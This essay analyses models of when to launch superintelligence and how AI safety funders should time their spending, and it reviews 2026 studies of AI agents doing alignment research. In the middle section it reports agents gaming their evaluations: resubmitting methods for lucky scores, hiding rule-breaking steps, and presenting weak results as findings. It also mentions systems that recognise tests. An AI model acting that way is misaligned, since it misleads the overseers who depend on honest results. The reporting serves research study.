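Each year of waiting lets researchers make the AI safer, but it also leaves the world exposed to other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder with a minimal model of this trade-off, published in 2021. In a simple version, launching t years from now carries a risk of catastrophe of

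P = P0 × exp(−kt)

P0 is the risk of launching today, and k is the yearly rate at which research lowers it. Other dangers destroy civilisation at a rate of m a year. The chance of surviving both is

exp(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting one more year costs about m × (1 − P), because another disaster makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. It gains about k × P, the amount by which research lowers the risk in that year. The cost and the gain are equal when

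P = m / (k + m)

The best plan is therefore to wait until the risk has fallen to that level and then launch. The table shows the results if P0 is 20% and m is 0.2% a year. Launching at once would give an 80% chance of a good outcome.

| Yearly rate of learning, k | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 10% | 23 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
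| 50% | 8 years | 0.4% | 98.1% |

Very slow and very fast learning both shorten the wait. If the learning rate k is 50%, researchers do most of the learning within a few years. If k is below 0.8%, waiting isn't worthwhile, because the other dangers do more harm each year than research does good. The wait is longest, at about 40 years, when k is about 2.3%.

A long wait can still achieve very little. If k is 1%, waiting eighteen years raises the chance of a good outcome by only a third of a percentage point, while if k is 10%, launching at once instead of waiting would lower that chance by almost 14 points.

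The best waiting time also depends on which dangers the decision-maker counts. A government that estimates a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would wait only 8 years if k is 10%, and would launch at a risk of 9% rather than 2%.

### A model in which learning speeds up at the end

Bostrom, a philosopher and the author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would be best for people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, while a successful one leads to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

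On these assumptions, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about eight months. The earlier example had almost the same rate of learning but justified a wait of about 23 years. The wait is shorter here because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which raises the loss from waiting from 0.2% to 2.5% a year.

He then drops the assumption that people learn at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they don't know exactly how the final system will work. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which fades as researchers run out of easier problems. He tries these rates:

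| Period | Length | Yearly reduction in the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| After that | 1 year | 25% |
| Later work | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| The long run | No limit | 2% |

At these rates, the first 1.3 years with the system cut the risk by 48%. Researchers working beforehand, who cut the risk by 5% a year, would need almost thirteen years to do as much. The first 0.3 years with the system, less than four months, cut the risk by about as much as seven years of earlier work.

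But twenty years of early work at 5% a year cut the risk by 64%, more than the whole burst does, while two years cut it by only 10%. So even if researchers always learn fastest at the end, the slow early work contributes more in total if AGI takes longer than about thirteen years to arrive.

The next table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best length of pause between building AGI and launching it, if early work and later work both proceed at 5% a year. The percentages are the risk of launching today, before any early work. The calculation gives less weight to more distant years and allows for people's dislike of risk.

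| Years until AGI exists | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur in the table because Bostrom assumes that learning slows down at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. He chose those points as illustrations. Until someone measures how fast researchers learn from a new system, the table supports being able to pause more strongly than it supports any particular length of pause.

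In another version, the decision-maker can also shorten the time before AGI. Suppose AGI is twenty years away and launching today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 18.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

At his rates, that plan would carry a risk of about 26% at launch, compared with about 10% for letting the twenty years pass and then pausing for 11 months. The riskier plan scores higher in the model because about two in five people now alive would die during the wait, and because later benefits count for less. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would probably choose the safer plan.

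### Learning how dangerous the system is

Researchers with a finished system can also learn how dangerous it is, which may change the decision to launch even if they can't make it any safer. Bostrom's last version includes this kind of learning. When AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk.

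One pass lowers the chance that the system started with a risk of 80% or more from 43% to 19%. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed date. If AGI existed today and later work proceeded at 5% a year, the average wait would be 1.4 years for a system that started with a 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started with a 99% risk.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the same case, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later work proceeds at 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that pass their tests launch sooner. People now alive are better off with testing in both cases, though by less than 4%.

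The benefit is small partly because the model includes few tests, with only two in the first 1.3 years at Bostrom's rates. The tests are also crude, since a system with a 50% risk passes half the time. Better tests could be worth much more, but only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The model counts only the interests of people now alive, and Bostrom assumed its rates of learning rather than measuring them. It is about when to launch, not which research to do or which timeline to prepare for. Bostrom says the model doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

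In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to be happy, or the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said he didn't endorse the narrow view as a complete guide, but thought it was worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible one.

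The advice to hurry depends heavily on giving future people no weight. Another participant tested this by rebuilding the basic model and supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, still 25 times what people have now. Every case in Bostrom's basic table that had called for an immediate launch now called for a delay of at least four years.

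The same participant found a mistake in that table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait should be about 31 years, not 14. The formula in the paper's appendix confirms this. The correction doesn't affect the later versions.

A third critic thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely medicine is to extend lives without AGI. Bostrom does consider a case in which such a breakthrough lowers death rates to the post-AGI level as soon as AGI exists. Far fewer people would then die during a pause, so the best pause would be longer. He also notes that the breakthrough is more likely on a long timeline. But he gives it no probability, so his main results don't account for a development that could make waiting much more attractive.

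If the best plan today is to wait three years, the basic model implies that the best plan a year from now is to wait two, because a year of research will have lowered the risk. A commenter's objection that people redoing the calculation next year would again choose to wait three years therefore seems mistaken. The launch would keep being postponed only if research achieved nothing but people still expected it to. Bostrom sees a different reason for endless delay, which is that the people who control the date may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

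A good pause also has to be feasible. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause and use its lead for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, and the AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leader was two months ahead. At Bostrom's fastest rate of learning, a two-month pause would lower a 20% risk only to about 16%.

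A longer pause would need an agreement between companies or governments, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Development might continue in secret or move to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance more abruptly afterwards. A pause that comes too early might also look pointless, making people less willing to pause later, when it would help most. This last danger gives people who accept his account of learning a reason to save their political influence, and perhaps some of their money, until AI is close to arriving.

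### Can AI do the late learning?

The burst of learning in Bostrom's model depends partly on the new system helping with safety research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 give some idea of how much today's AI can help. Both relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran the training for about half an hour and scored the result on several tests. It then tried again, building on what the other agents had found.

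The best methods reduced all ten faults, raised scores on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial closer to the situation Bostrom imagines, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 training examples. The retrained model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

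The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would do well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs. Some resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

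The second study gave agents questions that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

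The agents started well, with ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unused.

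Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents had to raise a score that people had already chosen, while the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as a good answer and notice when to start again. If stronger models have the same weakness, people will learn quickly at the end about dangers they have a good test for, and more slowly about other dangers.

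Building tests would then be one of the best uses of the early years. Chen and colleagues also found that agents who raised a model's score on only one test did not improve the model generally, so researchers would need several different tests for each danger. But a test that works on today's models may fail on a system that can recognise it as a test, so some of this work will have to wait until close to arrival as well.

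Other parts of safety research may never have a reliable test. People might then accept an AI's work because it looks convincing, even if it contains a serious error that neither they nor other AIs notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. It would be worse than an obvious failure, because people who wrongly believe they have a solution will go ahead with a launch they could have refused if they had known.

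Suppose automated research appears to have lowered the risk from 20% to 2%, but there is a 10% chance that a hidden error makes all of it useless. The real risk is then 3.8%, almost twice what it seems. More research of the same kind could not bring it below 2%, because the possibility of the error alone contributes that much. A pause spent on such research would achieve less than Bostrom's rates imply, and the people in charge would not know that it had fallen short.

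Across dozens of rounds of revision, the automated reviewers never recommended accepting either of the agents' failed papers, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. So AI could already recognise some bad research that it couldn't repair. Neither study addressed the harder question of whether AI could recognise a subtle error in a new theory of alignment.

### Leaving unfinished research for AI

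If AI will do much of the late research, people may influence that research by starting work they have no time to finish. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, makes this argument about theoretical research that would take humans decades. Even a very incomplete line of research gives people something specific to ask an AI to develop. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

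The argument would hold even if a long timeline were very unlikely, because AI could make the research useful on a short one. Nesov had in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the study of what goals and rational choice would mean for an artificial agent). He contrasted them with methods for examining or controlling current models, which people are more likely to be able to use soon anyway.

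Charbel-Raphaël replied that a short timeline still makes such research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. He argued that it takes time away from regulation and the safety of existing systems, and that passing on a wrong theory could lead AI researchers in a bad direction. He added that people who already do this kind of research have an obvious motive to believe it will matter. Davidmanheim sided with Nesov, because the first AI able to help with research might still come long before superintelligence.

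If Charbel-Raphaël's estimate is right, Nesov's argument still holds but won't change many decisions. Suppose a theoretical project does 100 units of good on a long timeline, and a practical one does 40 on a short timeline and 10 on a long one. If unfinished theory were worthless on a short timeline, the theoretical project would be better as long as the chance of a short timeline was below 69%. If unfinished theory keeps a tenth of its value, that limit rises only to 75%. If it keeps half, the theoretical project is better however likely a short timeline is. The case for long research on a short timeline therefore depends on how much value unfinished theory keeps, which Nesov didn't estimate and nobody has measured.

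Chen and colleagues came closest to testing it. They gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas did not improve the results. This counts somewhat against Nesov's view, but the ideas were short proposals for raising known scores, not theories that people had developed for years. All the agents also read the same human literature first, so the result doesn't show that earlier human research was useless to them.

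People would also need access to AI able to do the research. In the longer discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one participant thought that the leading companies would ignore a line of research their managers didn't respect, so researchers should start building its credibility now. Another answered that the best models reach the public quickly, so outsiders could use them to continue the work. A third expected companies to keep more of their computing power for their own projects once AI could automate research. If that happens, outsiders may be unable to finish their work in time, even if they have the right question and a partial theory.

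The same participant who stressed credibility recommended leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. The two summer studies support this advice, since agents did the engineering well in both. The advice doesn't suit work that depends on slow observation. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for years, and an AI that arrives later can analyse only the records they have kept. Similarly, a pause of a few months would be too short to collect evidence on how people's trust in AI advisers changes over a decade.

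## A spending model in which research and influence lose value

AI safety funders must decide how much to spend now and how much to save until AI can do more of the research. Savings grow, funders learn more about what to buy, and whatever they buy today will have lost some of its value by the time AI arrives. But AI may arrive before they have spent their savings.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this problem with equations and used a computer to search for the best spending plan. Their model includes money, research and influence, whereas the illustrative model with invented numbers had one kind of knowledge and no money. In their model, research and influence lose value at different rates.

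### How the model works

In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. "Research" covers everything that would help if the funder had full control of the AI, including written findings, trained researchers and safe AI models. "Influence" is the control the funder actually has over AI development, for example through personal contacts or government policy.

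Let M be money, R research and I influence. The funder spends x million dollars a year on research and y million on influence. With Cook and Corlouer's default settings, the three stocks change each year as follows:

change in M = r × M − x − y

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Savings grow at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents on x and y produce diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget buys only 23% more research. Before interest and depreciation, spending $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year, which is a strong reason to spread spending out.

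The term I^0.3 means that influence helps to win more influence, since people are more willing to listen to an organisation they already trust. The factor c represents competition. It falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, because each dollar achieves less as more groups try to sway AI companies.

Research and influence combine into "preparedness", S:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

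In this formula, research can partly make up for a lack of influence, and vice versa. Suppose the funder has 100 units of each and spends nothing for ten years. Research falls to 74 units and influence to 8, which lowers preparedness from 100 to 36. Preparedness would be 84 if only research had faded and 45 if only influence had.

Preparedness determines the chance of success through the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the illustrative model, with an extra setting, l, for its steepness:

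chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−l × (S − S0)))

S0 is the preparedness that gives an even chance. (One published version of the formula lacks the "1 /" and so would give probabilities above 100%.) Cook and Corlouer chose three levels of difficulty, and the last two columns of the table follow from these.

| Problem | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Steepness, l | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Gain from one extra unit in 2022 |
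|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units | 3.8 percentage points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units | 0.9 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units | 0.2 points |

The last step accounts for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. It also gives later success 2% less weight for each year of delay, because some other catastrophe might come first.

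### Knowledge may outlast the ability to use it

To estimate how fast research goes out of date, Cook and Corlouer asked how much of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. They guessed between 1% and 30%. They converted this into a yearly rate by dividing by 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28. Dividing by 28 gives a loss of about 4% to 16% a year, which means research loses half its value in 16 years at the lower rate or 4 years at the higher rate.

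Their default rate of loss for all research is much lower, at 3% a year, or a half-life of 23 years. This could be right if much of the field's work has little to do with language models. For example, if half of all research loses 10% of its value a year and the other half loses 1%, 41% of the total value remains after 28 years, close to the 43% that would remain at a steady 3%. But after four years the mixture has lost 18% of its value, compared with 11% at a steady 3%. A rate that looks reasonable for estimating losses by 2050 can therefore be too low for the next few years.

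The choice of depreciation rate matters a great deal because spending on research has diminishing returns. At 16% a year, the funder has to replace about five times as much research as at 3% to keep its stock constant. Since ten times the money buys only twice the research, the replacement costs more than 250 times as much. The sensitivity tests that Cook and Corlouer describe individually include interest, discounting and diminishing returns, but not the depreciation of research.

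The model assumes that influence fades much faster, because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind or new companies may enter the field. The assumed loss is 25% a year, which halves influence in 2.8 years. The 90% range for the half-life runs from about three months to under five years.

| Share still useful | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, default rate (3%) | 94% | 74% | 55% |
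| Language-model research, slow end (4.3%) | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| Language-model research, fast end (16.4%) | 72% | 19% | 4% |
| Influence (25%) | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |

At the default rates, today's research keeps more of its value if AI arrives in two years than if it arrives in twenty, but less than twice as much. Influence keeps 90 times as much. So on these guesses, the best argument for preparing for a short timeline is that people who can get their advice followed now may not be able to later. In 2020, Kokotajlo leaned towards short timelines for much the same reason.

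The factor of 90 is probably too high even within the model, because existing influence makes new influence cheaper. If the funder spends just enough to keep influence steady, an extra unit of influence takes about four years to halve instead of 2.8, and only about 3% of it is left after twenty years.

Waiting to buy influence until it is needed doesn't solve the problem either. Once competition has had its full effect, a dollar buys a thirtieth of the influence it did in 2022. A funder on a long timeline could end up with sound research that nobody is willing to act on.

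The model uses one rate of decline for all influence, but some kinds last longer than others. A friend on a company's safety team may leave next year, while a law or a government agency can last for decades. Someone preparing for 2046 therefore has reason to prefer lasting institutions to personal contacts. The model cannot show how much better institutions would be, because it combines both in a single stock.

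### How fast to spend

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, funders were spending at most about 3% of their AI safety money a year. In nearly every case they tried, the best plan was to spend faster. The table gives their approximate averages for 2022–2030, with ranges for the hard problem because the essay's text gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Best share of capital to spend each year | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
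|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium problem | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard problem | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

In each case, roughly half the spending goes to research and half to influence. Shorter timelines call for faster spending at every level of difficulty. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if the median is 2030, but a reason to save if the median is later.

The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder who is far from the steep part of the curve and has decades left can invest until they have enough money to reach it. A funder with eight years left has little time for investments to grow, so they can reach the steep part only by spending heavily.

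The next table compares the best plan with spending a constant 2% a year on research and 2% on influence.

| Gain over spending 4% a year | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Medium problem | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard problem | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

These gains are relative, so a 15% gain on a 30% chance of success adds 4.5 percentage points. The model isn't accurate enough to justify the decimals, which would change with a different guess about any of the main inputs. The pattern is still informative. Within the model, whether the funder finds the best plan hardly matters when the problem is hard and arrival is late.

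Cook later varied almost all the inputs at random instead of fixing each at a best guess. The best constant spending rate was then only 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These rates are much lower than the 25–35% for short timelines. They are rough too, because he ran few samples, but they are a better guide for someone who doesn't know which row or column of the table is right.

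A second version of the model counts people, skills and trust as capacity, as well as money. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can use it up on direct work, such as adding safety features to current systems, which loses half its value in about 17 months. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses no more than about 3% of capacity a year on direct work at first. With a 2030 median, it uses 5–10%. This version separates lasting investments from work that soon goes out of date, and it supports concentrating on the investments until arrival is fairly close.

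### An earlier model without depreciation

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, had already asked whether a shorter timeline means spending faster. In his model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it friendly. If enough research has been done by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and can use whatever money is left; otherwise, everyone dies.

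He also found that donors should spend faster on shorter timelines, but his rates were far lower:

| Median time until AGI | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | A peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Part of the difference comes from the value Dickens gives to leftover money, since donors who can do good with it after AGI have a reason to hold some back. In an earlier draft he gave it no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, in some cases everything at once. A commenter thought that draft was more sensible, arguing that surviving matters far more than having extra money afterwards. Dickens replied that he had changed the model to show that the result held even when donors had something else to spend money on.

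His model also doesn't include influence, and research never loses value in it. The link between short timelines and fast spending therefore comes from the risk of still holding the money when AGI arrives, not from knowledge going out of date.

When someone asked about labour instead of money, Dickens tried a case in which labour invested in recruiting and training grows by 20% a year. With a median date of 2050 and only 1% of the necessary workforce in place, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050. He wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, and a field that did no research for three decades would have little to teach its recruits. Still, the result fits the general point that growth makes waiting worthwhile if there is enough time.

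### Keeping money for a late warning

Cook and Corlouer's main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. They also considered a "fire alarm", a point at which funders learn that AGI is close and can spend much faster. A warning six months ahead, with 10% of the money spent in that time, raised the model's measure of success by 36%. A warning a year ahead, with 20% spent, raised it by 56%.

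These gains are surprisingly large because the assumptions about late spending are pessimistic. For research, the exponent falls from 0.3 to 0.05, so doubling the budget yields less than 4% more. The model assumes that secrecy and panic would make money less useful, and that only a few people inside the leading company would have the access needed for useful work. In contrast, Bostrom expects the months after AGI exists to be the best time for learning, though he means for researchers who already have access to the system.

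The economist Philip Trammell found an error in this part of the model, which Cook later acknowledged. The value of spending after the warning depends on the unit of money, which should make no difference. Suppose funders spend $400 million a year on research after the warning. With spending expressed in millions, lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the research they get by almost four-fifths. With spending expressed in billions, the same change raises it by about a quarter, because 0.4^0.05 is larger than 0.4^0.3.

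The main tables exclude late spending, so this error doesn't affect their figures. But Cook has not recalculated the gains of 36% and 56%, and they are best treated as a sign that a warning could be very valuable.

It is also unclear whether expecting a warning should make funders spend more slowly beforehand. In the main version of the model, the warning unexpectedly raised the best rate of early spending, perhaps because it works like having more money. But according to the essay, leaving the warning out of the random-input version would probably raise the rate. Cook has since added that the spending rates in the main results are likely too high if there will be many good opportunities after a warning. This later view is easier to understand, but nobody has settled the matter with a corrected model.

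Much larger sums now depend on the answer. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for giving away most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress when AI improves AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold.

MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, puts the figure at 30–50%.

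Her main objection is that other donors' money will grow too, since future donors who take AI seriously already own shares in AI companies. Someone who gives a billion dollars this year might provide half of all the funding. If they wait until their money has grown tenfold, other donors may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and their ten billion would be about 1% of all giving. This assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of the total, which is only roughly true. But in the earlier models of *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020), more spending by others also makes giving now look better. Giving later looks better in the simplest of those models, where nobody else spends anything and the movement doesn't grow.

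Carol N also argues that donors learn to give well by giving early. New organisations need time to find out what works, and donors can learn from results only after they have funded something. On this view, a donor who waits for better knowledge will learn less than one who spends part of the money along the way.

The disagreement depends heavily on how well late spending works. With Cook and Corlouer's usual exponent for research, ten times the money in a given year buys twice as much research, and a hundred times buys four times as much. With their late-warning exponent, ten times the money buys 12% more. If a donor could hire almost any number of capable and trustworthy AI workers, ten times the money might buy nearly ten times the research, and waiting would look much better. But by the time that many are available, the most dangerous decisions may already have been made.

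### Betting on one timeline

In most of Cook and Corlouer's cases, it is a mistake for someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon to save for a late arrival on the grounds that nothing can be done in time for an early one. Saving is the better choice only if success is very unlikely now, a few decades of work could make it achievable, influence either stays affordable or isn't very important, and the risk of other catastrophes is low.

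The example has a median AGI date of 2030 and a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately, which puts the funder about 69 units of preparedness short of an even chance. Research can largely replace influence, and the yearly discount is only 0.5%. If even decades of spending couldn't give a realistic chance of success, there would be no reason to save for the long timeline either, and the best plan would be to spend at a steadier rate.

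The opposite bet is to spend heavily now even though AI will probably arrive late. This makes sense if research can't replace influence and influence quickly fades or becomes expensive. Their example has a median AI arrival date of 2050 and medium difficulty. They wanted more people to investigate this bet, because only those who act early can make it.

The two examples differ in whether good research can succeed without influence over the people who build AI. People have more reason to wait and learn if they expect companies to adopt any safety method that works, and more reason to act while companies are still listening if they expect them to ignore inconvenient advice.

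Both bets are about when to spend, though, and are little help in choosing which research to do. In the model, a dollar buys the same kind of research in 2022 as in 2040, and that research loses 3% of its value each year. The equations don't account for the possibility that researchers close to AI's arrival could choose better projects.

### What it is worth to know the date

If the best spending plan depends on the timeline, better forecasts should improve it. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated the size of that improvement. He took two forecasts, with median dates of 2027 and 2039, and worked out the best spending plan for each. He then measured how much a funder would lose by following the plan for the wrong forecast.

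According to his summary, a funder who was almost certain of the later date and became almost certain of the earlier one would gain 40% by changing plans. A funder whose view changed in the other direction would gain 20%. In his worked example, with medium difficulty, the gains are 35% and 20%. These gains are as large as those from correcting the funders' low rate of spending.

Across all his cases, Cook found that people who were wrongly confident in a short timeline gained the most from learning the truth, more than those who discovered that time was short. Their gain was especially large if the problem was hard, because they would otherwise have used up money that could have grown for years. This doesn't fit well with his summary, so it is safer to conclude that strong confidence in the wrong date is harmful whether that date is too early or too late.

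If a funder's probability for the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points, the new plan is almost no better than the old one. Even a move from 40% to 60% gains very little, because an uncertain funder's plan is already a compromise between the two timelines. Funders who are undecided between the two dates therefore gain little from refining their forecast unless they expect it to change their minds a lot.

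### What shorter forecasts change

The dates in the tables are four years closer in 2026 than they were in 2022. The 2030 median was eight years away in 2022, so it is equivalent to a 2034 median for someone deciding in 2026. The other two columns correspond to about 2044 and 2054. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two adjusted dates, while the AI Futures Project gives a roughly even chance of arrival before 2028, far earlier than any median in the tables.

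The model also isn't well suited to such early dates. Its curve for arrival dates starts at zero, so it gives little probability to the next year or two. Cook and Corlouer say that giving those years more probability in their second version would inevitably raise the initial rate of spending.

A simpler rule gives similar results for a fairly short timeline. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* describes a donor who wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes money irrelevant. The donor gives 20% of the original sum each year if that will happen in five years, or 10% if it will happen in ten. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely can put half the money into each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a range of possible dates and a median of seven years, the donor starts by giving about 20% a year. That is close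 to the 25–35% in Cook and Corlouer's shortest case, although the rule leaves out research, influence and diminishing returns.

The link between shorter timelines and faster spending is fairly robust, since it holds in models with very different assumptions. The advice to spend more than 3% a year also looks sound for anyone who expects AI within about ten years. The exact rates are much less reliable, partly because funding has changed.

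The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety. Cook and Corlouer based this on an estimate that the wider effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. His company, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the essay's publication. Without his money, the movement's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, whereas the model starts with a growth rate of 20%. In one test, halving the starting money lowered the model's measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22. They also found that slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though that rate stays above the rate at which funders were then spending.

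Funding may have recovered since then. The talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) put yearly safety spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars and predicted billions more soon from shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI. If that happens, money may not be the main limit. Forethought warns that by 2045 the safety community could have plenty of money but few good ways to spend it, if the field is crowded or the most important work has moved to China. The model can't capture this because it uses the same formula for returns to spending in every year.

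Cook and Corlouer considered the omission of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. All research in the model comes from the funder's own spending, but in reality companies and universities also do a great deal, and AI agents now do some. If outsiders will solve the technical problem anyway, the timing of the funder's research grants matters little. Influence might still matter, since somebody has to make sure companies use the solution.

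Trammell raised a related doubt about treating all donors as one. If there are several, each has to consider how the others will respond, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. He thought the model was a good starting point but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. Cook agreed that the point about donors was fair but thought the simplification worked well enough because AI safety donors share a goal. He now thinks money will most likely be useless after AGI and favours giving more aggressively.

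Finally, the funder in the model can't change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer thought this made little difference on short timelines, where they expected funders to have almost no power to delay it. That is less obvious now that the heads of AI companies are discussing a slower pace. If influence today could delay AGI by even one year, it would be worth more than the model implies, and people would have another year to use the research already done.

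## Which timelines to prepare for

A funder can use spending models to decide how fast to act, but not which AI arrival dates to prepare for. To choose the dates, she also needs to know how much difference her work could make on each timeline and how valuable that difference would be.

MacAskill and Taylor separate two kinds of work. The first makes an AI takeover less likely. Its leverage on a given timeline is

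cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The second kind improves the rest of the future, for example by preventing a coup. It matters only if humans keep control, so its leverage is

chance of avoiding takeover × improvement in the value of the future

Forethought measures value on a scale from 0, for a future in which AI has taken over, to 1, for the best future people could achieve.

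Knowledge affects every factor in these products. The more a planner can foresee today, the more she can reduce the risk of takeover now. What people learn later makes takeover less likely even without her help. That leaves her less risk to reduce, but it makes her efforts to improve the rest of the future more likely to matter. This later learning can therefore be a reason to prepare for short timelines when working to prevent takeover, and for long timelines when working to improve the rest of the future.

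### What the future is worth at three dates

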